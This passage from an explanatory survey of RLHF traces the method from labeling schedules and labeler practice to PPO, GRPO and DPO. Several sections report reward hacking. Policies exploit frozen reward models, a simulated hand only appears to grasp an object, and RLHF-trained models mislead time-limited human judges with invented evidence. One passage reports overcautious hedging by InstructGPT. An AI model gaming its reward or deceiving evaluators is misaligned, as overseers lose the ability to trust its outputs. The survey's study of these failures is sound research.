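The paper's introduction gives 71% rather than 64% for the Reddit comparison, with no explanation. With 1,024 posts, the standard error of the 64% figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of posts probably does not explain the gap. The two figures may come from different training runs or versions of the evaluation.

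Models trained with online labeling also scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with the reference summaries. On news, they averaged 28.7, compared with 25.6 for batch labeling, but on Reddit posts the averages were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the ROUGE gap could be largely noise between training runs.

The same warning applies to the human preferences. People preferred the online model 64% of the time. They also preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 almost as often, 60% of the time, and that result looks like noise. The online model's result is somewhat more convincing because the news comparison came out the same way, but that is still only two pairs of runs.

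The test also put one-time labeling at a disadvantage. One-time labeling gives researchers time to check the labels, but they had expected to need online labeling, so they collected even the one-time labels with the same fast turnaround. The people who judged the final summaries also came from the same labeling service as the training labels, and the researchers had come to distrust those labelers' preference for copied sentences. A policy that receives more labels from these people during training may get better at pleasing them without getting better at summarizing.

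### Why OpenAI gave it up

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online labeling was necessary for their best summarization results, but they decided to stop using it for three reasons.

One reason for the switch was that online labeling made the system much more complicated and slowed down development. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all had to run together, and an error in any one of them could break the whole run.

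Experiments were also hard to debug because the researchers could not easily change one part while keeping the others fixed. When something went wrong, they often had to find the problem in a simpler setup, such as training only the reward model, and then switch back.

Quality control was the third problem. The labeling service, Scale AI, tested its workers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labelers had already agreed on. These test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so they looked just like the real ones at the start of a run, but as the policy changed, a worker could in principle tell them apart. Scale AI also evaluated workers while they were labeling, so by the time it identified a poor one, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes long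 after.

As a compromise, they proposed collecting labels for the original model, training a reward model, and freezing it while the policy trained. They would then collect labels for the new policy and repeat. Each round could take as long as the labelers needed, and the researchers could work on the reward model separately. As support, they cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that online and batch training performed about equally well.

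The reasons for switching to batch labeling were mainly practical. Ziegler and colleagues had not shown that batches would produce better policies from the same labels, and no later OpenAI paper on language models reported that comparison with human labelers.

### Four rounds of summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* adopted the compromise in 2020. The paper calls its method "offline", although the 2019 paper used that word for one-time labeling. Labelers judged large batches of summaries, and the researchers then trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far.

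They trained four generations of reward models. The counts in this table are sums of the paper's figures for each pair of sources. A comparison counts as involving PPO if at least one of its two summaries came from a policy trained with PPO. The last column also includes best-of-n summaries, which a reward model picked from several candidates.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Involving PPO | Involving PPO or best-of-n |
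|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 | 4,192 (10%) |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 (6%) | 8,985 (19%) |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 14,680 (23%) | 24,059 (37%) |

The first reward model learned only from summaries written by Reddit users and by a supervised model. By the fourth, more than a third of the comparisons included a summary that an earlier reward model had helped produce. Labelers could therefore reject many of the errors that optimization against the earlier reward models had encouraged, much as the labelers of 2018 could reject an agent's new ways of exploiting its reward model. The delay before these corrections was longer than in 2018.

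The last round, especially, gave the final reward model training examples roughly like the summaries it would have to score. More than 4,000 of the round's comparisons were between summaries from a policy 19 nats from the supervised model, and the smaller of the two final policies ended up 18 nats from it. Two policies at similar distances can still write different summaries, but these two started from the same model and were trained with the same KL coefficient, so their summaries probably had much in common.

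InstructGPT's reward model probably had less of this protection. Ouyang and colleagues say that labeling and training can alternate continuously, but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies. They do not report how many came from PPO policies, or whether another round would have improved the result.

### Why could text models cope with a frozen reward model?

The first labels were more useful for text than they had been for games. In *Pong*, clips of a random agent showed almost no scoring. A supervised summarization model already wrote readable summaries, some of them good, so the first labels on its output covered many of the qualities that mattered later. Pretraining also helped the reward model generalize from those labels to new wording.

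The KL penalty then limited how far the policy could move. The 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy ended 14 nats from the supervised model. A typical summary was therefore about 1.2 million times as likely as under the supervised model, but over 48 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.3 per token. The supervised model would rarely have produced the same summary, though most of the individual token choices were ones it was already likely to make. The Atari agents of 2017 had no comparable constraint, and keeping them close to their starting policy of random play would have been pointless.

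Wu and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. They show that, with a KL penalty, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from a fixed set of comparisons, as long as the set contains enough responses of the kind the best policy would give, even if it doesn't cover every possible response. Halving the remaining error takes about twice as many comparisons, while an earlier result for the same general type of preferences required four times as many. In principle, samples from the reference model can supply these responses, but the bound behind that claim is very loose at a KL coefficient as small as the 0.05 used in 2020. The theorem shows why a strong penalty makes fixed data safer, but it does little to explain why a weak one worked.

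Text models differed from Atari agents in how far the policy moved during training, and the number of updates is a poor guide to that. InstructGPT's policy did train less, generating only about 256,000 responses. But the summarization policies each generated a million summaries of up to 48 tokens. That is as many as 48 million token choices, nearly the same as the 50 million steps of an Atari run.

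The 2020 over-optimization experiment supports this view, since policies trained against one frozen reward model got worse only after moving far from the supervised model. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same failure in three Atari games. Freezing a reward model is therefore unsafe for text too, if the policy can move far enough.

The contribution of repeated rounds is harder to estimate. The 2019 models trained on one-time labels also had a pretrained start and a KL penalty, but they still did worse on summaries than the models trained with online labels. This suggests that new labels help further, but the comparison has the weaknesses described above. A direct test would have trained a 2020 policy against a reward model that had learned from 64,709 comparisons of supervised summaries alone, but nobody ran one.

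### The price of working in rounds

The obvious drawback of batch labeling was a slower response to errors. The 2019 system trained 20 reward models over a run of two million responses, an average of one per 100,000. In 2020, a single reward model scored all of the million summaries the policy generated. If, early in the run, the policy began producing a flawed kind of summary that scored well, it could keep doing so until the end.

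With batch labeling, the researchers also lost the ongoing human judgments that had shown whether the model was improving. During a run, they could watch only the reward model's score and the KL divergence. To find out whether the summaries had improved, they had to stop and ask people, as they did in the over-optimization experiment, which took several additional training runs.

Each round also needed a policy to sample from, and reinforcement learning with the larger model took a great deal of computing, so all of the PPO policies whose summaries were labeled had 1.3 billion parameters. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on summaries from the larger supervised models, but none from a PPO policy of its own size, so it scored the larger policy partly by what it had learned from a smaller policy's mistakes. This worked well enough, but a larger policy might exploit errors in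 the reward model that a smaller one would miss.

Finally, batch labeling required researchers to decide when to run each round and what to include in it. Of the final comparisons, 63% involved no summary from PPO or best-of-n. An online system would have collected more labels on the current policy's summaries. The early labels still helped train the reward model to recognize a good ordinary summary, but nobody measured whether a different mix would have been more efficient.

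Batch labeling let researchers check the labels before using them, train the reward model several times and keep the best version, and repeat a policy run without calling the labelers back. These were considerable advantages for models that took hundreds of GPU-days to train.

Rounds can be a week apart instead of months. For the assistant it described in April 2022, Anthropic updated both the reward models and the policies about once a week with new human feedback. It called this "iterated online" training. People judged recent models, but the reward model did not change with every new label, so in the terms used here this is batch labeling with short rounds. A weekly schedule limits how long an error can go uncorrected and still leaves some time to check labels.

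### New samples without new labels

Anthropic's phrase can be confusing because later work often uses "online" to describe the responses rather than the labels. A policy can train on responses it has just generated even if no person has judged anything for months. In PPO, the policy always trains on its own new responses, which the reward model scores.

Many later systems use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The standard form is offline, meaning the pairs are fixed before training. In an online form, the current policy generates new responses during training, and a judge, usually another model, decides which are better.

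| System | Does the policy train on its own new responses? | Do people label responses from later policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agents, 2017 | Yes | Yes, throughout training |
| Atari with a frozen reward model, 2018 | Yes | No |
| Text with one-time labels, 2019 | Yes | No |
| Summaries, 2020 | Yes | Yes, between rounds |
| Offline DPO | No | No |
| Online DPO with a fixed reward model as judge | Yes | No |

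*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online" in the newer sense, describing the original RLHF method as online because it trains on samples from the current policy. By that definition, the frozen-reward agents of 2018 were online too, although Ibarz and colleagues trained them to show what happens without online feedback. Wu and colleagues analyze an algorithm that is online in both senses. At every step it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, obtains a new preference between them, and refits its estimate to all the preferences so far.

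Sampling new responses allows the policy to be trained on what it currently writes, but the reward model needs new labels to learn whether those responses are good. If the labels are old, training can push the policy toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, with nobody correcting those errors.

### Is online training better today?

Comparisons of online and offline preference training usually test new responses, so they don't settle the question OpenAI faced in 2019. The results are also mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* cites three recent papers suggesting that online training often works better than training on a fixed set of responses, but argues that offline methods are still worth developing.

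*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, reports the opposite. It compared online and offline DPO with the same external reward model as judge. In the online version, the policy wrote 16 responses at a time and the reward model scored them. Offline training gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept that gain. Online training stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and varied much more.

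*CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop. The policy changes its responses to suit the reward model, which then scores responses that increasingly reflect its own biases. In the offline version, the reward model labels a fixed set of responses once, so the policy cannot search for new errors. The feedback loop would be the same problem that the 2018 frozen-reward agents had, in a different setting.

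The experiment does not establish that explanation. A policy that exploited its reward model heavily should get worse, as the Atari agents did, but the online policy mostly failed to improve. The paper also cites a theoretical result that online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which could limit the gains even with a perfect reward model. The comparison used only one reward model. Having people label some of the later responses would have shown whether the reward model was scoring them wrongly.

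The conflicting results could both be right if the benefit of new responses depends on the judge. A judge that stays accurate on the policy's latest text can point out mistakes that a fixed dataset does not contain, but one with stable biases will reward those biases more and more consistently. None of these comparisons varied only the judge's accuracy, so this explanation is only plausible.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places online preference training between offline methods and full reinforcement learning. According to the survey, online training exposes errors in how the policy currently ranks responses, which fixed comparisons can miss. But it can learn only from what the policy writes, so the survey presents it mainly as a way to reshape existing behavior. New labels have the same limit, because people can't reward a good answer that the policy never produces.

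*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes current practice as sending batches of responses to annotators and using reward models as automatic raters during online fine-tuning, because having people choose and judge examples live is expensive. It treats the performance benefit of collecting more data during fine-tuning as obvious and focuses on how to combine that data with an existing set of preferences. In practice, developers must therefore decide how often people should check and update the automatic rater, and published comparisons do not yet support a general rule.

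## How did the work of the human labelers change?

In 2017, labelers compared clips using four arrow keys: left and right chose a clip, up meant a tie and down meant "can't tell". In 2022, InstructGPT's labelers had to judge whether advice was safe, whether an answer was true and which of up to nine responses a stranger would find most useful.

### Five minutes of Atari, then thousands of clips

Christiano and colleagues described each task in a sentence or two and asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never played.

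The instructions also covered awkward cases. If the agent had died before the clip began, the clip counted as average play, but a clip that might contain even one frame of the death counted as bad. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to stay close to a red dot. Labelers were supposed to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one in which it was near the dot for a while and far away for a while.

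Labelers used that last rule to judge a clip as a whole. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. The two clips tie if the penalty is the distance itself, but if it is the square of the distance, the average penalties are 2 and 1, and the steady arm wins, as the instructions required. The researchers had hidden the reward formula from the agent, but they described part of it to the labelers.

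Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet. One departed from the usual schedule, which made the Hopper robot's progress irregular. The paper gives no figures for how often contractors agreed with one another.

### Text made the question harder

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues explained their tasks to Scale AI with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. For the descriptiveness task, labelers were to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks or smells. A good summary had to be useful, state the important points accurately and make sense on its own.

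These instructions did not rank the qualities. If one summary got a name wrong and another left out the main event, the labeler had to decide which fault was worse. The researchers found this hard too. They suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both faults are real.

The 2020 instructions listed the criteria in order of importance. Labelers were to consider first whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then its clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The separate 7-point ratings for coverage, accuracy and coherence were used only to evaluate finished models.

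Before comparing two summaries, and without having seen the post, labelers also wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story can miss. One reference summary in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which might suggest a couple who have been together for three years, but the post is about a man going to the beach with someone he met a few days earlier.

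### From a labeling service to a trained team

In 2019, the researchers mostly dealt with labelers through Scale AI, which selected and monitored them. In 2020, they built their own labeling website and managed the labelers much more closely.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements in a video call.

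The researchers monitored the labelers throughout the project. About 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that answers could be compared, and the researchers occasionally labeled the same comparisons themselves. They dismissed the weakest performers. To detect gradual changes in standards, they also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the Reddit references in most batches. The share of votes each received stayed roughly constant.

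It is hard to say how much each of these measures helped. Removing the labels of people who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, although the hiring process had already excluded some poor labelers.

### Forty people for any request

InstructGPT's labelers needed different skills, because customers' prompts could be about almost anything, including sensitive topics. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test with four parts:

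- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive,
- agreement with the researchers on rankings of responses,
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts,
- the candidate's account of which topics and cultural groups they could judge well.

When screening labelers, the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments on flagging sensitive speech and ranking outputs, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written demonstrations, but they applied these cutoffs flexibly. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with the labelers, and again used a chat room.

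For each response, labelers gave an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses. An earlier form asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but labelers had to guess too much about how someone might use the text. The researchers replaced that question with narrower ones, including whether the response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

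This group's judgments reflected both its own tastes and guidance from the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. In a voluntary survey, 19 labelers gave their nationality, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Most comparisons went to only one labeler, so the data usually can't show where others would have disagreed.

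### How often did people agree?

The papers report agreement for different formats and different groups:

| Study and type of judgment | Labelers with each other | Labelers with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four, sentiment | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| 2019, best of four, Reddit summaries | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| 2020, better of two, supervised model's summaries | not given | 77% | 73% |
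| 2020, better of two, all training data | 72% | 73% | not given |
| 2022, InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | not given | not given |
| 2022, labelers who supplied no training data | 77.3% | not given | not given |

The 2019 figures come from an appendix to the paper. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, apparently by mistake.

Much of the rise in agreement from 46% to 72% could come from the change from four options to two. Two people who choose at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. In the earlier example, four responses had scores of 1.3, 0.5, 0 and −0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers would choose them 51%, 23%, 14% and 11% of the time. The chance that two labelers pick the same one is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, about 35%. If the same labelers judged the same responses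 in pairs, they would agree about 59% of the time on average.

Correcting for the agreement expected by chance does not fully solve the problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the same labelers in the example score 0.13 on the four-way choice and 0.18 on the pairs.

Comparing labelers with researchers within each study is safer. On Reddit summaries in 2019, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time but with labelers only 38%. In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the labelers had come closer to the researchers' standard, though not that the standard was right.

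Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reanalyzed the 2020 comparisons and found one pair of summaries that split 22 labelers evenly and another on which all 22 agreed because one summary was clearly better. Researchers in the 2020 study agreed only about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy and about 80% on easier pairs. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

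InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed more often than the screened ones, possibly because the unscreened group judged responses that differed more in quality. The paper does not explain the gap.

The comparisons that labelers agree on most do not always make the best training data. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set that mixed clear and contested cases produced the most accurate reward model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. But on news summaries rated by experts, the model trained on the clearest cases tracked factual consistency much better, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the mixture. Choosing easier comparisons can therefore change which qualities a reward model scores highly.

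### Why ratings left the training data

Ziegler and colleagues gave up their early 1-to-10 ratings partly because good labelers used the scale differently. If one labeler gives two summaries an 8 and a 7, and another gives them a 6 and a 2, they agree on the order, but a reward model trained to predict the numbers would have to fit two different scales.

Ratings were still useful for evaluation, where no policy was trained on them. The 2020 researchers gave labelers written definitions for scores of 1, 4 and 7, and a summary with even a small unsupported claim could score at most 5 for accuracy. InstructGPT's reward model learned only from the rankings, although labelers had also rated every response.

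### People reward what looks right

Training and monitoring can make labelers more consistent, but they can't help with an error that nobody can see. When OpenAI's simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, more careful labelers would still have given it credit. They needed better information, which they got from lines added to show depth. This example contradicts the claim by Leike and colleagues, in DeepMind's 2017 announcement, that a person can "spot and correct any undesired behaviours".

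Text can look right for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Labelers can recognize a cautious tone more easily than they can tell when caution is unnecessary.

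In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and compared their judgments with the known answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the trained models' wrong answers cited invented or selectively chosen evidence.

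People with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of these errors, but the time limits were not unusually strict, since labelers in 2020 spent roughly two minutes or more on each comparison of summaries. Two tasks also can't show how common the effect is.

### Could AI judges replace labelers?

The main argument for AI judges is that they are cheap and fast, and can work as well as people on some tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google replaced human comparisons of Reddit summaries with a language model's. People preferred the resulting policy to a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human comparisons. They had no preference between the two policies when comparing them directly. An AI judge can also apply the same written criteria to every response, and can run a program's tests before a person finishes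 reading the code.

Summaries of short posts are a favorable case, however, because people can check them fairly easily. When nobody can reliably check the answers, agreement with human judges is weak evidence that an AI judge is right. For example, an AI judge that sees only the video of the simulated hand lacks depth information, just as a person watching it does.

AI judges also have biases. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but that the models they tested could favor an answer because of its position or length. Newer judges may be less prone to these biases, but a single judge repeats its biases across millions of scores, while different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Human preferences also still affect the scores, because people choose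 the model and write its criteria.

AI can also help the labelers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* proposed this in 2020 for tasks that people can't easily evaluate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and they caught about as many real bugs.

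## Is training a language model this way still long-horizon reinforcement learning?

The agents of 2017 acted in games and simulators with their own rules, and they received a reward at every step. A language model usually gets one verdict on a whole response, from a person or an AI judge. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's setting as a "bandit environment", in which the model gets a prompt, writes a response and receives a score that ends the episode. But PPO, the algorithm they used, treats every token as a separate action. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them affects how an algorithm assigns credit and which of its parts researchers can leave out.

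### Steps in a game and tokens in a text

In an Atari game, the next screen depends on the agent's action and on rules the agent does not know. In *Breakout*, for example, the ball keeps moving while the paddle stands still. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor, γ, of 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots. By a common rule of thumb, such an agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives 100 steps for Atari and 200 for the robots. At 15 steps per second, 100 Atari steps are about seven seconds of play. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when an episode has no end. This mattered for the Atari agents because the researchers hid the end of each game from them.

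Even within those seven seconds, the agent depended heavily on its value function. Each Atari update added up the predicted rewards from at most five steps (a third of a second) and used the value function to estimate all later rewards. If moving the paddle now saves the ball two seconds from now, the agent can learn this only once the value function gives the new position a higher value.

For a language model, the next state is simply the old text plus the chosen token.

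| System | What determines the next state | When the reward model gives a score | Discount factor | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | Action and game rules | Every step | 0.99 | No end visible to the agent |
| Robots, 2017 | Action and simulated physics | Every step | 0.995 | Fixed |
| Style and summaries, 2019 | Chosen token | Once, at the end | 1 | 24 tokens (style), up to 75 (summaries) |
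| Summaries, 2020 | Chosen token | Once, at the end | 1 | Up to 48 tokens |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Chosen token | Once, at the end | 1 | Up to about 1,000 tokens |

A discount factor of 1 means no discounting. The opening of a response matters as much as the ending, so there is no reason to discount it. With a factor of 0.99, the first token of a 48-token summary would still get 62% of the credit for the final score, but the first token of a 1,000-token response would get about 0.004%.

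Although a long InstructGPT response contains ten times as many actions as the Atari agent's effective horizon, generating text is simpler than playing Atari games because nothing outside the model reacts until the response is complete.

### Two descriptions with the same basic update

*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting models to user preferences without further training, describes text generation at the token level. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and an action is one token from the vocabulary. The current state and action fully determine the next state, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. This is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning.

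The alternative is to treat training as a contextual bandit problem, a simplification that Liu and colleagues say many RLHF methods make. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler chooses a machine and gets the payout at once, and the choice doesn't affect the next round. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees some information before choosing. In RLHF, that information is the prompt, and the whole response is one action, chosen from an enormous number of possible ones.

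The simplest way to train a policy in either setting is the policy gradient. The model writes a response y to a prompt x and receives a score R. Training then changes the network's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(y|x),

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the parameters. A response with a high score becomes more likely. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a three-token response is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

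log π(y|x) = log π(y1|x) + log π(y2|x, y1) + log π(y3|x, y1, y2).

The update therefore splits into three parts, each weighted by R. The token-level description gives the same three parts. It weights each token by the total reward that follows it, which is R for every token when the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted.

Suppose a model answers "How was the film?" with "It was great". It gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the whole response has a probability of 0.08. The reward model scores the response 1.5. The network computes a raw score for each possible token, then converts these scores into probabilities. Raising the chosen token's raw score changes the logarithm of its probability p at a rate of 1 − p. The update therefore pushes the three raw scores up in proportion to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 and 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20. These numbers are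 the same whether we treat the response as one action or three. With a discount factor of 0.99, treating it as three actions would reduce the first two numbers to 0.735 and 0.297, while treating it as one would leave them unchanged.

### Where the value function makes a difference

Weighting each update by the raw score works on average but is noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores between 1 and 2, each update makes the sampled answer more likely, even a bad one, and the better answers become more likely than the worse ones only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual score, removes much of this noise, and the result is called the advantage.

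In a bandit, the baseline can depend only on the prompt, while in the token-level description a value function can give a new estimate of the final score after every token. Suppose the estimate is 1.0 before the model writes anything, 0.9 after "It" and 0.9 after "It was". The final score is again 1.5.

| Weight on each token | "It" | "was" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
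| Score minus one baseline for the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value function, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value function, λ = 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Value function, λ = 0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The setting λ controls how much the method relies on the value function. With λ = 1, a token's weight is the final score minus the estimate just before that token. With λ = 0, it is how much the token changed the estimate, so "great" gets all the credit and "It" gets a little blame. A lower λ reduces noise further, but if the value function is wrong, the update is wrong on average.

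*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used λ = 0.95, so early tokens got most of their credit from the predictions of a separate network, the value function, rather than from the summary's single final score. In a 48-token summary, the final score has a weight of 0.95^47, or about 9%, in the first token's advantage. The value function's estimates at later positions supply the other 91%.

The quality of the value function therefore mattered. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared a value function that shared the policy's network, as in 2019, with a separate one. The separate network led to clearly higher reward but took more memory. It can start as a copy of the reward model, which may explain part of the gain. The comparison doesn't test whether training needs a value function at all.

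### Penalties and clipping for each token

The KL penalty on a response is also a sum over tokens. Suppose the reference model gives the three tokens in the example probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.05, and β is 0.1. The penalties are 0.022, 0 and 0.139, or 0.161 in total. A bandit method subtracts the total from the score and gives all three tokens a weight of 1.34. InstructGPT applied the penalty at each token. Without a baseline, this gives weights of 1.34, 1.36 and 1.36, because the second and third tokens could not affect the penalty on the first. The two updates are the same on average, but the token-level update is less noisy.

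With clipping, however, the two descriptions lead to different algorithms. PPO can use a batch of responses for several updates, so the policy soon differs from the version that generated them. PPO divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under that earlier version. In InstructGPT, a token with a positive advantage stopped contributing to the update once this ratio passed 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stopped once it fell below 0.8.

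A bandit method would apply the limits to the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 48 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no token comes near the limits, but the response becomes 61% more likely. If only two tokens change, with ratios of 1.3 and 0.77, both are outside the limits, but the response is about as likely as before.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, applies clipping to whole responses instead of individual tokens, because the score is also given to the whole response. It adjusts the ratio for length, since the unadjusted product of token ratios would fall outside the clipping limits for almost every long response.

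InstructGPT was therefore a mixture. Its environment was a bandit, but its value function, KL penalty and clipping all worked on tokens.

### Training without a value function

If a response is one action, a simpler algorithm may be enough. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy gradient described above, usually with a baseline. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere argued that REINFORCE suits RLHF better than PPO. PPO's safeguards were meant for policies that start from random weights and can be ruined by one bad update. A fine-tuned language model starts out much better and puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic. In their experiments, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time.

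They favored REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. If four responses score 1.3, 0.5, 0 and −0.2, the first has a baseline of 0.1 and an advantage of 1.2. The others have advantages of 0.13, −0.53 and −0.8. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, introduced a similar method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.58, so the advantages are 1.55, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.04. These are the RLOO values multiplied by a single factor, which changes from prompt to prompt. When all the scores in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their small standard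 deviation turns minor differences into large advantages. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping for each token, so it too mixes the two descriptions.

PPO for language models usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. In the 2020 summarization work, the value function was as large as the policy. RLOO and GRPO save memory by replacing the value function with extra responses to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

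### Does the value function help?

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the reference summaries. RLOO with four responses per prompt won about 78% of the time, REINFORCE with a simple baseline about 71%, and PPO about 68%. PPO's reward was also highest with λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value function. PPO has more settings to tune than the other methods, so imperfect tuning could explain part of its lower win rate. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that training a model to write short summaries requires a value function.

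Mathematics is a harder test, because one wrong step can spoil a long solution. In *VinePPO* (2024), Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value function was barely better than chance at identifying the most promising of several possible next steps. They replaced it by having the model write several endings from a point in the middle of a solution and using the share that reached the correct answer as the value of that point. This method beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with up to nine times fewer updates.

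The method works because a language model can restart from any state by reading the text up to that point. *VinePPO* also found that token-level credit was useful for these problems, but that the value function estimated it poorly.

A better-trained value function can change the outcome again. In *VAPO* (2025), Yu Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Ordinary PPO scored 5%, DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a value function, scored 50%, and VAPO, which has one, scored 60%. VAPO trains the value function before the policy starts to learn, and it raises λ for long responses so that the final reward still reaches the early tokens. Without this early training, the score fell to 11%. VAPO also includes several other changes, so its 10-point lead over DAPO can't be credited to the value function alone. The drop to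 11% is clearer evidence that a poorly trained value function can be worse than none.

Together, these results suggest that a value function is optional for short responses and can help with long ones if it is accurate. The bandit description fits best when few tokens separate a choice from its score.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO removes both the value function and the separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues derived it in 2023 from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, that formula is

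r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The policy π* is the best one for the reward r, so a policy implies a reward. Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l becomes

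loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

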